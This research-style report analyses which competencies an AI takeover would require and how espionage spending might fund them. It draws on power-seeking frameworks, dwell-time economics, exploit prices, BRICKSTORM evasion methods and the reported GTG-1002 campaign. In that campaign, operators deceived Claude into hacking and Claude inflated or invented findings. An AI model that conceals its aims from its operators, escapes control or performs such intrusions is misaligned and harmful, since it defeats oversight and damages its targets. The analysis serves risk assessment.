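# What espionage, ransomware and military operations pay for, and which AI takeover prerequisites that money funds

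## AI takeover prerequisites and the three kinds of buyer

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems seize power over human affairs and keep it against human opposition. Researchers usually treat it as the extreme case of loss of control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably adjust a system's behaviour through oversight, intervention, correction or shutdown. People can lose control without a struggle, by handing over more and more decisions because their rivals do so or because they trust the machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between this passive form and an active one, in which the system works around human oversight. A takeover is the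 active form, since the system has to overcome human resistance.

To do that, the system would have to hide, keep its access to the networks it had entered, act quickly in many places and keep running once nobody was helping it. Intelligence services, ransomware gangs and armed forces have long wanted several of these skills for their own reasons, and they pay for them. Some of that money now goes into AI. Whether it brings AI systems closer to being able to take power depends on which skills it funds.

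### Motives and competencies

In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups the conditions that must hold before an AI system goes "rogue" into agency, motivation and incentives. By "rogue", he means that the AI seeks power in problematic ways its makers did not intend.

The agency conditions require a system that can search over plans, choose among them by some criterion and carry them out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, since a language model may be able to plan and still produce its output in some other way. The system must stick to the plan it chose, and its search must include at least one plan for going rogue, which requires a fair understanding of the world and of its own position in it. The motivation conditions require that some of the system's aims concern outcomes in the world,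 over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little from hacking into extra computers.

Even then, going rogue has to be the better choice by the system's own standards. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has about a fifty-fifty chance of successfully hacking her company's payment system. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run, while failure could mean arrest. She would also have to lie and steal, which she dislikes. Her alternative is to keep her ordinary job, which she may like well enough.

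In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that the system weighs such things roughly as an expected value, and on that assumption the comparison fits in one line. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of the power gained, I the system's aversion to what it must do on the way, F the badness of a failed attempt and S the value of the best alternative to going rogue. Going rogue is then rational when

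p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S, which is the same as p > (S + F) / (A − I + F),

provided that A − I + F is positive. At even odds the employee should steal only if A − I exceeds 2S + F: the money, less her distaste for the theft, must be worth more to her than twice her present life plus the harm of failing.

A more competent system has a higher p, so two systems with identical motives can choose differently if only one of them could win. Competence also lowers I, since a very capable system has many routes to power and can pick one that violates none of its inhibitions. As p approaches 1, F stops affecting the choice. Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this extreme case, where takeover is easy and can happen in many ways, and that they become much less clear without it. His framework assumes that the system judges its own chances fairly well, but an overconfident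 one might try early and fail.

In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research divides the competence an AI would need for takeover into stages. A system might quietly sabotage computer security or safety research while still doing its assigned work. It might escape its developer's control. It would then still have to out-compete humanity, which Redwood Research stresses would be hard even if a reckless company made the escape easy. The group roughly guesses that, without special precautions, AI systems able to triple the pace of AI research would carry risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The guess rises to 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. The group calls these guesses very uncertain, but they put most of the danger at high levels of competence.

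In this report, a takeover prerequisite is a competency that an AI system would need in order to seize and keep power against human opposition. This is narrower than Carlsmith's use of "prerequisites", which also includes motives. Spies, gangs and armies have no evident reason to pay for an AI system with ambitions of its own, so any effect their money has on takeover risk should come mainly from making AI systems more competent.

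### Two published lists

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be enough. *SysAdmin* reports a list of five competencies: agency, deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research. Uuk and colleagues use eight properties, some of which, such as reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), are more tendencies than skills.

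The most widely used list comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, who named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting software flaws, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection.
- Deception: making people believe falsehoods, which includes keeping track of what to withhold.
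- Persuasion and manipulation: shaping beliefs and getting people to do things they otherwise would not.
- Political strategy: the social modelling and planning needed to gain influence among many actors.
- Weapons acquisition: getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when obstacles or adversaries interfere.
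- AI development: building new AI systems or improving existing ones.
- Situational awareness: a model's knowledge of what it is, where it runs, and whether it is in training, under test or in real use.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its environment, earning money, renting computers and running many other AI systems on them.

They present the list as incomplete and expect the worst scenarios to combine several items. Later work still uses it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a risk category that includes eight of the nine items, leaving out only long-horizon planning. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two campaigning organisations, based their website TakeOverBench on all nine, matching test results to four takeover scenarios. The thresholds are loose, as a change to the site shows. It first counted a model as fully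 capable on one autonomy measure if the model succeeded half the time at tasks that take a human expert 8 hours. In January 2026, the site raised this to 40 hours after a reader pointed out that METR, a group that measures AI autonomy, had used that figure as a first guess at a warning level.

A second list comes from *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 security research report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. It describes AI systems that could plan and run cyber campaigns for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, such a system could carry out an operation that would otherwise take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. Besides offensive skill, it would need five "core tactics" to keep going: setting up and maintaining the machines it runs on, coordinating its many copies, obtaining computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown,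 and adapting and improving itself as defences change. An agent that has escaped its operators, or that they have deliberately left on its own, needs all five. Operators who stay in charge can do some of the work themselves, for instance by preparing the servers in advance.

The two lists complement each other. Shevlane and colleagues set out what a developer should test a model for, so they group skills by the harm those skills could do. Ee and colleagues say much more about servers, money and upkeep, because they started from what an operation needs to keep running.

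### The working list

Neither list can be used unchanged to compare buyers, because some items combine skills that different buyers value differently. Cyber-offence, for example, includes both quick break-ins and staying undetected in a network for years. The table splits such items and adds two competencies that neither list contains, for a total of eight. In the table, "operator" means the person or organisation that runs an AI agent and gives it orders, and "target" means the person, organisation or network that an operation is directed against.

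| Competency | Meaning | Nearest items in Shevlane and colleagues | Nearest items in Ee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment from the target | Keeping an operation unnoticed by its target | Cyber-offence, deception | Evading detection and shutdown |
| Lasting access | A foothold in a network that survives reboots, repairs and password changes | Cyber-offence | Persistent access, an offensive skill outside the five tactics |
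| Speed | Acting before defenders can respond | None | None, though they describe it as an advantage of AI agents |
| Scale | Working on many targets at once | Self-proliferation | Coordination, command and control |
| Reliability under command | Producing the ordered effect, at the ordered time, within the ordered limits, and stopping when told | None | None |
| Acquiring money and computing | Earning, stealing or renting what an operation runs on | Self-proliferation | Acquiring computing and financial resources |
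| Operating without human support | Staying in working order with no person helping | Self-proliferation, long-horizon planning | Infrastructure; adaptation and improvement |
| Concealment from the operator | An agent's hiding of its actions or aims from those who run it | Deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation | Evading detection and shutdown, once an agent has slipped its operator's control |

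Concealment has two rows in the table because hiding from a target is different from hiding from one's own operators. A spy service wants its operations hidden from the target but fully visible to its own officers. An AI system attempting a takeover would have to deceive both groups. Some techniques may carry over from one kind of concealment to the other, but a buyer who pays to deceive targets has every reason to fear a system that can also deceive its operators.

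Reliability under command is only partly a takeover prerequisite. A takeover plan needs steps that work on the first try and in the right order, which is consistent with Carlsmith's condition that a system stick to its plan. But a takeover also requires a system that does not stop when told. Reliability is also scarcer than headline results suggest. METR estimated that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take an expert 6 hours and 34 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks that take 55 minutes. Many steps in a break-in allow only one attempt, because a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

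There is limited evidence that current systems have these competencies. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Of the properties they reviewed, strategic deception is the closest to concealment from the operator and had the broadest support, with seven study assessments. Autonomous replication is the closest to running without human support, and the two studies of it had conflicting results. The review mainly shows what researchers have managed to test, and is a weaker guide to what the newest systems can do because models have improved since then.

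Persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition and AI development are among Shevlane and colleagues' nine items but have no row of their own. The three buyers are only slightly involved in each. Spies and criminals write deceptive emails, and gangs haggle over ransoms, but advertising, electoral politics and consumer software are much bigger customers for the skill of persuading large numbers of people. Intelligence services help governments understand foreign politics, and human officials then decide the strategy. Armed forces acquire weapons with budgets, factories and legal authority, whereas the item on the list concerns an AI system that has none of these and must get weapons by other means or help someone else build them. Military research into new weapons would need a separate study. AI companies are the biggest funders of AI development, and they pay for it directly because it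 speeds up their main business.

These omissions limit what the comparison can show. AI development may matter more to takeover than anything in the table, and Redwood Research ties its risk guesses to it. Finding that spies or armies pay for few takeover prerequisites would therefore be weak evidence about the total risk, and would only mean that the risk comes mostly from other sources.

### What the three buyers want

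A buyer is anyone who spends money to obtain a competency, whether by purchasing it, hiring people who have it or building it in-house. The three kinds of buyer want different things. Espionage services want information, and a source of information is usually worth more the longer it stays open. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them in order to extort a payment, so at some point they have to announce themselves. Armed forces want a military effect, such as disabling a radar while aircraft pass, and they need it to happen on the commander's schedule without spreading beyond the intended target.

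Judging by these ends alone, spies should value concealment and lasting access, gangs should value speed and scale, and armies should value reliability under command. This usual three-way division is a guess from motives until evidence on payoffs, prices and purchases supports it, and plenty of buyers do not fit it. North Korea is a state, but it stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Elliptic, a company that traces such thefts. Members of APT41, a Chinese state-linked group, spied for the government and also attacked video game companies with ransomware for their own profit. A military that gains access to a rival's power grid years before any war behaves like a spy service until it orders an attack.

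The buyers also differ in means. RAND, an American research institute, ranks cyber operations by the resources behind them. A crime syndicate can put up to 10 people and $1 million into a single operation, while the most capable states can put up to 1,000 people and $1 billion into a top-priority one. Ee and colleagues therefore expect states to adopt highly autonomous agents first and criminals to follow as costs fall. RAND's figures cover whole operations, including salaries, servers and offices, and don't show what share goes into AI.

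### Uneven competence

It matters which skills a buyer pays for, because AI systems improve at some skills faster than others. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. The last weakness directly affects any system that has to work on its own.

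Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap extreme values at a chosen limit, such as three. The standard deviation of the results across tasks is the jaggedness index, J. A model that is the same distance above the human average on every task, or the same distance below it, has a J of zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, and J fell to 0.91. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to generalize from, but it does show a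 large weakness disappearing within one generation of models.

A jagged system may depend on people for what it does badly, and Morris and colleagues suggest that this lowers the risk of its slipping out of control on its own. Ee and colleagues similarly argue that if full autonomy requires a cyber agent to have a minimum level of every necessary skill, the agent will become fully autonomous only when its slowest-improving skill reaches that level. Suppose a system is excellent at hiding but very bad at paying for its own servers. Money spent on better hiding then brings it no closer to independence, but the same money spent on the servers might. A weak skill is not always a strict limit, though, because Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes provide a missing capability.

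It is less settled whether spending shapes a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a formal theory in which this pattern follows from where training effort goes, and calls for experiments on real training runs to test it. Morris and colleagues think training towards specific goals may make models more jagged. They also think jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system would eventually teach itself whatever it lacked. In that case, buyers could affect the order in which the gaps close, and perhaps the dates, but would have little influence on which capabilities systems eventually have.

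### Funding pressure

Funding pressure is spending that makes AI developers improve a particular competency more than they would have anyway. A buyer can spend a lot on a competency without having this effect. Four questions help distinguish spending that has it from spending that doesn't.

1. Does the buyer value this competency? Payoffs and prices are the best evidence, because a buyer who gains nothing from an extra month of hidden access will not pay for it for long.
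2. Does the buyer seek it in AI, and not in people or equipment? An army can get faster decisions from better radios, and a gang can get into more networks by buying stolen passwords.
3. Is the spending large enough, or focused enough, to change models? Much of it may go on an agent framework, the software that lets a language model plan, use tools and act over many steps, while the model underneath stays as it was. A small sum aimed at one neglected skill could matter more than a large general contract.
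4. Would the improvement have come anyway? If ordinary customers already pay for a skill, a spy agency's order adds little.

A firm "no" to any of the first three questions, or a firm "yes" to the fourth, means little or no funding pressure on that competency, however strong the other answers are. The fourth is the hardest to answer because it asks whether the competency would have developed without the buyer. All three buyers would like AI agents that plan well, for example, and takeover would require it. But Carlsmith points out that AI companies already aim for planning and coherent execution, since a good assistant or employee needs both. General planning ability would therefore probably have developed anyway, so it has no row of its own in the table. A single buyer can make more difference to a competency with few civilian customers, such as staying hidden in a hostile network.

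## Concealment and lasting access: what espionage rewards

Long-running espionage depends on concealment from the target and on lasting access, which security writers call persistence. An intruder can have one without the other. A spy program that runs only in a phone's memory may be very hard to find, but it disappears when the owner restarts the phone. A backdoor written into a server's startup files runs again after every restart, but anyone who reads those files can see it.

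Anonymity differs from concealment in that the target may know about the break-in but not who did it. Ransomware gangs announce their attacks but need anonymity to avoid arrest. Spy services usually want both, and may get them from different sources. Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023) describes how Predator, phone spyware that a group of companies called Intellexa sells to governments, sends stolen data through a chain of servers to obscure which customer is behind it. According to Gentile, Malhotra and Ventura of the security firm Cisco Talos, leaked sales proposals made the customer responsible for this anonymity, while Intellexa supplied the program that hides on the phone. If the phone's owner finds that program, the spying ends, even though the servers may still hide the customer's identity.

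### What a day of access is worth

Suppose that access to a target yields information worth v per day. Let h be the detection rate, the chance per day that the target discovers an intrusion it has so far missed. If h never changes, the chance that the spy is still in place after t days is e^(−ht). Multiplying each day's value by that chance, and adding up all the days of a long operation, gives

∫₀^∞ v·e^(−ht) dt = v/h.

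This is the value of one day multiplied by 1/h, the average number of days before discovery.

To illustrate how this affects a spy's priorities, suppose the information collected is worth $10,000 a day (v) and the chance of losing access is 1% a day (h). The spy then lasts 100 days on average and collects $1 million. Halving h doubles both the time and the total. If the information never goes out of date, entering five days sooner adds nothing to the average total, because access also ends five days sooner on average. If the information loses its value T days after the planned entry, the average total is v(1 − e^(−hT))/h, and entering five days sooner raises it by extending the collection period to as much as T + 5 days.

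| Time until the information loses its value | Planned operation | Detection rate halved | Entry five days sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $259,000 | $279,000 | $295,000 |
| One year | $974,000 | $1,678,000 | $975,000 |
| No limit | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Concealment is worth far more than a quick entry when an intruder needs access for a year or more, but over 30 days a quick entry is worth more. The target has only about a one-in-four chance of noticing the intruder in that time anyway, so better concealment adds little. A spy service that wants a rival's negotiating position before a summit next month should therefore pay for speed. Concealment matters most when the information stays useful for much longer than an intruder can expect to go unnoticed. The same would apply to an AI system planning a takeover, which would need concealment badly only if its preparations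 took months.

Lasting access matters separately from concealment because a spy can also lose the foothold for ordinary reasons, such as a reboot or a replaced machine. If the chance of this is m per day, the expected value is v/(h + m). Suppose a phone restarts about once a week and h stays at 1%. Spyware that can't survive a restart lasts 6.5 days on average, and halving the detection rate only extends this to 6.8 days. Spyware that survives restarts lasts 100 days on average. Concealment is therefore worth little to a spy who keeps losing access for other reasons, unless getting back in is cheap and safe.

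The formula leaves out the files already on the network when the spy gets in. These may hold much of the network's value, and the spy can copy them in the first few days. If they are worth L, the total is L + v/h, and concealment increases only the second term. The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, though it depends on what the spy does. A spy who copies twice as much per day, and triples the detection rate by doing so, reduces v/h to two-thirds of its original value.

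### When to use a capability

A spy who is not yet inside must decide when to use a means of getting in, since using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a small model of this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They call the means a "resource", which might consist of one or more zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet patched) or include an insider.

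Their two main terms are easy to confuse with the similar ones above. Stealth, S, is the probability that a resource will still be usable in the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still be usable then if the owner doesn't use it now. Stealth describes how well a tool survives use, so a spy could lose a foothold and still keep the tool. Persistence describes how well a tool lasts unused, not whether a foothold survives a reboot.

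In each period the owner sees the current stakes, s, and knows only how likely the various future stakes are. The best policy is to set a threshold T and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let G(T) be the average gain when that happens, and let w be the discount factor, which they set at 0.9, so that a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today. The value of owning the resource is

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]·wPV.

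The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, takes the gain and keeps the tool with probability S. The rest covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)·w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die. With Persistence at 0.8 and Stealth at 0.1, the owner does best to wait for a roll of 3 or more, and the resource is worth 4.29. If Stealth rises to 0.8, using the resource no longer shortens its life, so the owner should use it on every roll, and its value rises to 12.50. Greater Persistence instead favors waiting for higher stakes. When Stealth is half of Persistence, the best threshold rises from 1 to 4 as Persistence goes from 0.1 to 1.

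Stealth is therefore worth a lot to buyers whose stakes are modest and constant, as in everyday espionage, because they can use a stealthy tool routinely. A tool that is easy to detect but stays usable for a long time if unused is better saved for a crisis, which is closer to how a military planner thinks. Axelrod and Iliev also expect a busier market for zero-days to lower Persistence, as more people find the same flaws, and to make owners use their tools sooner. AI systems that find flaws quickly should have the same effects.

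The paper's cases are a weak test of the model, because the researchers inferred the stakes and probabilities from events that had already happened. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, went undetected for 17 months and relied on four zero-days. The researchers infer high Stealth, low Persistence and very high stakes, all of which favour early use. A University of Kent blog post objected that users of the model must guess some probabilities and measure things that can't be measured, including the attack's effect. That is a good reason not to rely on the model for exact numbers. The direction of each effect is more dependable, since it holds across a wide range of guesses.

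### How long spies stay

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes widely used figures on dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that its consultants spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. It was also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

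The longest stays came from BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese groups have used against American law firms, software companies and outsourcing businesses. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) gives an average dwell time of 393 days. This is a mean, so comparing it directly with the 122-day median for ordinary espionage would exaggerate the difference. If the daily detection rate, h, is constant, the median is about 0.69/h and the mean is 1/h, so a median of 122 days corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.57% per day and a mean of 176 days. On that assumption, BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted a little over twice as long as ordinary espionage, and were worth proportionally more if each day was worth the same. This conversion is rough because real detection rates vary between targets and a few very long cases can pull up an average.

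Dwell time figures cover only the intrusions that somebody discovered. They omit the best-hidden operations, so they understate how long spies last. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Stack that he expected many organisations that looked for the BRICKSTORM group to find it had been inside for some time. Gizmodo reported that Google expected traces to keep surfacing for at least two years. There is probably some bias the other way too, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, so the figures also omit some quick failures.

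The start dates of long intrusions are also uncertain. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and Yoder and colleagues often could not tell how the BRICKSTORM intruders first got in because the evidence was gone. The overall median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, but this alone does not show that spies got better at hiding, because espionage groups also doubled their share of the groups Mandiant observed, from 8% to 16%. Mandiant thinks the number of espionage and North Korean cases likely explains the rise.

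A long stay might also result from poor defence, so the intruders' behaviour is better evidence that they valued it. They typically worked through one BRICKSTORM installation and kept two or more compromised devices as backups. They changed startup scripts so that the backdoor came back after a reboot. They often sought the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on Chinese economic interests. New email arrives every day, which fits the assumption of a steady v. They also downloaded whole repositories of source code, so part of their return came all at once.

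### What buyers pay

Prices offer a more direct check, as long as advertised offers aren't confused with sales. Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits (working attack code), used to publish the most it would pay for each type. Its 2019 list priced lasting access separately. The Daily Swig's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* reported a new category for techniques that achieve persistence on iPhones, at up to $500,000, and SecurityWeek gave the same figure. Zerodium was therefore offering up to that amount for a technique that only kept an existing intruder on the phone, without providing a way in.

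Zerodium's price list had no separate entry for concealment. It offered up to $2 million for a complete iPhone attack with persistence if it needed no action from the owner, and $1 million if it needed a single click. Amnesty International explains that zero-click attacks are more reliable and less likely to be discovered, because the target never sees a suspicious link. The extra $1 million therefore pays for some mixture of concealment and reliability, but the list doesn't show how much goes to each.

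Advertised prices can be well above or below actual payments. Amnesty International's industry sources said that a government buying a complete zero-click attack off the shelf would pay more than double the $2.5 million then on public lists. An unsigned web compilation, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), claims that brokers have usually paid 30–70% of their advertised maximum. Both claims can be true, since a broker can pay a researcher less than the list price and charge a government more. But the compilation does not show how it derived its range, so it is a weak basis for adjusting any particular price.

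The best-documented sales come from the criminal case of Peter Williams, a former executive at Trenchant, an American defence contractor that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. He admitted stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. The contracts described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* include one for about $240,000, one for $500,000 and one for $2 million. In total, his contracts promised him more than $4 million, of which he received at least $1.3 million. The unsigned compilation divides the $1.3 million by eight to get an average of about $162,000 per exploit. That understates the price, because the $1.3 million covers only upfront payments. The contracts promised an average of over $500,000 per exploit.

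The payment terms also suggest that the buyer wanted code that would keep working. Williams was generally due an upfront sum once the broker had checked that the code worked, then more if it continued to work. For the $500,000 exploit, he was to get $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000 each. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* confirms that the contracts included periodic payments for support. The compilation lists a similar arrangement from 2013, when the Italian spyware company Hacking Team agreed to pay $45,000 in three monthly instalments for a flaw in Adobe Flash.

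Such instalments reward keeping the exploit usable for a long time, rather than keeping any single foothold. The payments stop when the software maker patches the flaw, and the exploit's users can hasten the patch by getting caught. The buyer therefore has a stake in Stealth, in Axelrod and Iliev's sense. Gentile and colleagues explain that some customers protect themselves with a subscription that requires the seller to replace any exploit disabled by a patch. After a patch blocked Intellexa's Android attack in November 2021, the company added a new one to its product within six months.

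Leaked spyware proposals include prices for lasting access. Intellexa's 2021 offer was €13.6 million for a system that could watch 20 phones at once, with a year of support. A 2022 offer was priced at €8 million, and Amnesty International found that it covered 10 phones at once and 100 infections in total. Keeping an infection through reboots cost another €3 million, though the infection still would not survive a factory reset. Nobody has confirmed that a customer accepted these offers on these terms.

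The €3 million would buy more than 300 new infections at the price in the 2021 offer, which sold 100 additional infections for €900,000, or €9,000 each. Intellexa evidently thought that some customers would rather pay to stay on a phone than keep reinfecting it, perhaps because every new link gives the target another chance to notice. Predator could not survive a reboot on Android in 2021, but Intellexa was offering that feature by April 2022. Gentile and colleagues could not tell whether the company had developed the technique or bought it.

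Some spy services pay much less than Predator's customers do. In 2024 somebody leaked the files of i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for Chinese security agencies. The compilation, citing an analysis by the security firm SentinelOne, lists prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for access to an email inbox and $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. The contractor's customers seem to have paid for each result separately. The listed prices don't show how long the access lasted or whether customers would have paid more for a hack that was harder to detect.

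### Skill, or devices that nobody watches

Long dwell times could reflect great skill at hiding or just a good choice of hiding place. An AI system can learn the skill, but a hiding place that depends on the victim's neglect stops working once the victim starts checking it.

Much of BRICKSTORM's success comes from running on devices that companies monitor poorly. Companies normally protect laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour. Firewalls, VPN gateways and the systems that manage virtual machines often can't run it. Yoder and colleagues write that organisations also tend to leave such appliances out of their inventories and central logs. BRICKSTORM's makers wrote it in a language that runs on many kinds of system and installed it on these devices. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that the devices have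 little storage and leave investigators few traces to examine. An average intruder might remain on such a device for months.

Besides choosing good devices, the intruders took other steps to stay hidden. Investigators found one copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it silent until a set date months later. The intruders had installed this copy after the victim began investigating, so the group was watching the investigation and adapting to it. In the samples Mandiant recovered, the group never used the same control domain for two victims. It made some changes to a server only in memory, avoiding a restart that someone might have noticed. To steal password databases from well-protected servers, it cloned the virtual machines and read the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. It installed the backdoor using a temporary account, which it deleted shortly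 afterwards.

An AI agent could use both kinds of advantage, but it would acquire them differently. Targeting a firewall rather than a laptop is simple advice that Mandiant has published for defenders, so no buyer needs to fund a better model to get it. Writing code for unusual appliances is harder, but it is ordinary programming, which AI companies already have good reason to improve. The remaining skills are noticing that defenders have become suspicious, guessing what they will check next, and giving up a quick gain to avoid leaving a trace. Fewer ordinary customers want these skills, so a spy service's money could make more difference to their development.

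Nobody can say how many of the 393 days were due to the group's skill and how many to its use of unwatched devices. A fair test would compare the same group's dwell time on watched and unwatched devices, but Mandiant's published figures do not allow that. The discipline that Yoder and colleagues describe suggests that skill contributed something, though the group's strong preference for unwatched devices suggests that it did not trust its skill alone. Mandiant also says that the intruders who stayed longest often relied more on legitimate passwords than on custom malware, which makes them look like administrators. If defenders start monitoring these devices, choosing them will give spies less of an advantage, and spies will have more reason to pay for skill.

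### Spies who do not hide well

Some state espionage is not very stealthy. Axelrod and Iliev describe the Chinese army's long campaign against American defence and industrial companies, which vigilant targets often discovered. The campaign continued because many other targets had poor defences or had not patched known flaws. In their model, the army may have expected its tools to become useless soon anyway, or may have expected high Stealth against the weaker targets. Either expectation would justify using the tools at once when the stakes were low.

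The v/h formula gives a further reason when it is applied to several targets. Suppose a group breaks into N similar networks, each worth v per day. If the break-ins have nothing in common, their total expected value is Nv/h. A quiet campaign against 5 targets with a detection rate of 1% is then worth 500v, while a noisy one against 50 targets with a detection rate of 5% is worth 1,000v. A spy service with many interesting and badly defended targets can therefore gain by giving up some concealment, but one that needs a particular ministry's secrets has no other targets to add.

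Attacking more targets adds value only if the break-ins are kept separate. If they all use the same malware and servers, discovery at one target may expose the rest. The first discovery then comes N times as fast, and the total value is Nv/(Nh), which is v/h again, so fifty targets are worth no more than one. This may be why the BRICKSTORM group used fresh domains for each victim. It could also explain why a group might strike widely just before a patch. The patch will soon make the tool useless whatever the group does, so Persistence is close to zero and the group loses little if it is exposed.

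Mass exploitation by a state therefore narrows, but does not refute, the claim that espionage rewards concealment. Spies should pay most for concealment when targets are few, information stays valuable for a long time and a tool is expensive to replace. In other cases, they may want much the same speed and scale that a criminal gang wants.

### The campaign run with Claude

The best-known case of espionage with an AI agent looks more like this second kind. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers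 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Human operators chose the targets. Their agent framework then divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and passed them to several instances of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

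Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, judging from the volume and pattern of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that the claim met with scepticism. No outside group has published a check of the figure, which depends heavily on what counts as a unit of tactical work. Humans spent little time making decisions, but those decisions determined the operation's direction.

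The group seems to have wanted scale and speed, judging by how it used Claude. It worked on many targets at once, and at its peak Claude made several requests per second, which a careful intruder would not do. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. These errors waste the operators' time and can also expose an intruder, because trying a false password causes a failed login that a watchful target may notice.

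Lasting access was a smaller part of Claude's work. In one database theft, it created a backdoor account for later use. Anthropic's evidence also suggests that the group passed its footholds to other teams for longer operations after collecting what it wanted in the first phase. If so, the group used AI to get in and take an initial haul, L in the notation above, and left the longer operations to others. That division of labour would make sense for a buyer who values concealment but does not yet trust an AI agent to provide it.

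One campaign can't establish a pattern, especially when the evidence comes from the AI supplier. Anthropic says its systems eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. A group that used Claude sparingly and quietly would have been less likely to appear in such a disclosure, just as the best-hidden intrusions never appear in dwell-time figures. Anthropic also doesn't report how long the intruders stayed in any network, or whether any target noticed them before Anthropic sent out warnings.

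Mandiant reports that two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, query a language model while they run, to help them avoid detection. But Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and technical failures. Querying an existing model also provides very little funding for making models better at hiding.

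The same is true of the framework behind the Claude campaign. The group built it around standard open-source tools for testing network security, and its custom work went mostly into connecting those tools to Claude. This made Claude more useful to spies without changing the model. It also left the group dependent on Anthropic, which could watch what it was doing. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations over the ten days of its investigation.

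An AI company that monitors how its model is used adds its own detection rate to the formula. If the target would discover an intrusion at a rate of 0.5% per day and the AI company at 5%, the expected stay falls from 200 days to about 18. Better hiding inside the target's network would barely help, because the AI company is much more likely to discover the intrusion first. A group can avoid this danger by using the rented model only for the break-in, or by combining its own framework with an open-weight model, which it can download and run without the maker's supervision. Chinese groups that build their own frameworks therefore have a reason to do so besides any gain in performance.

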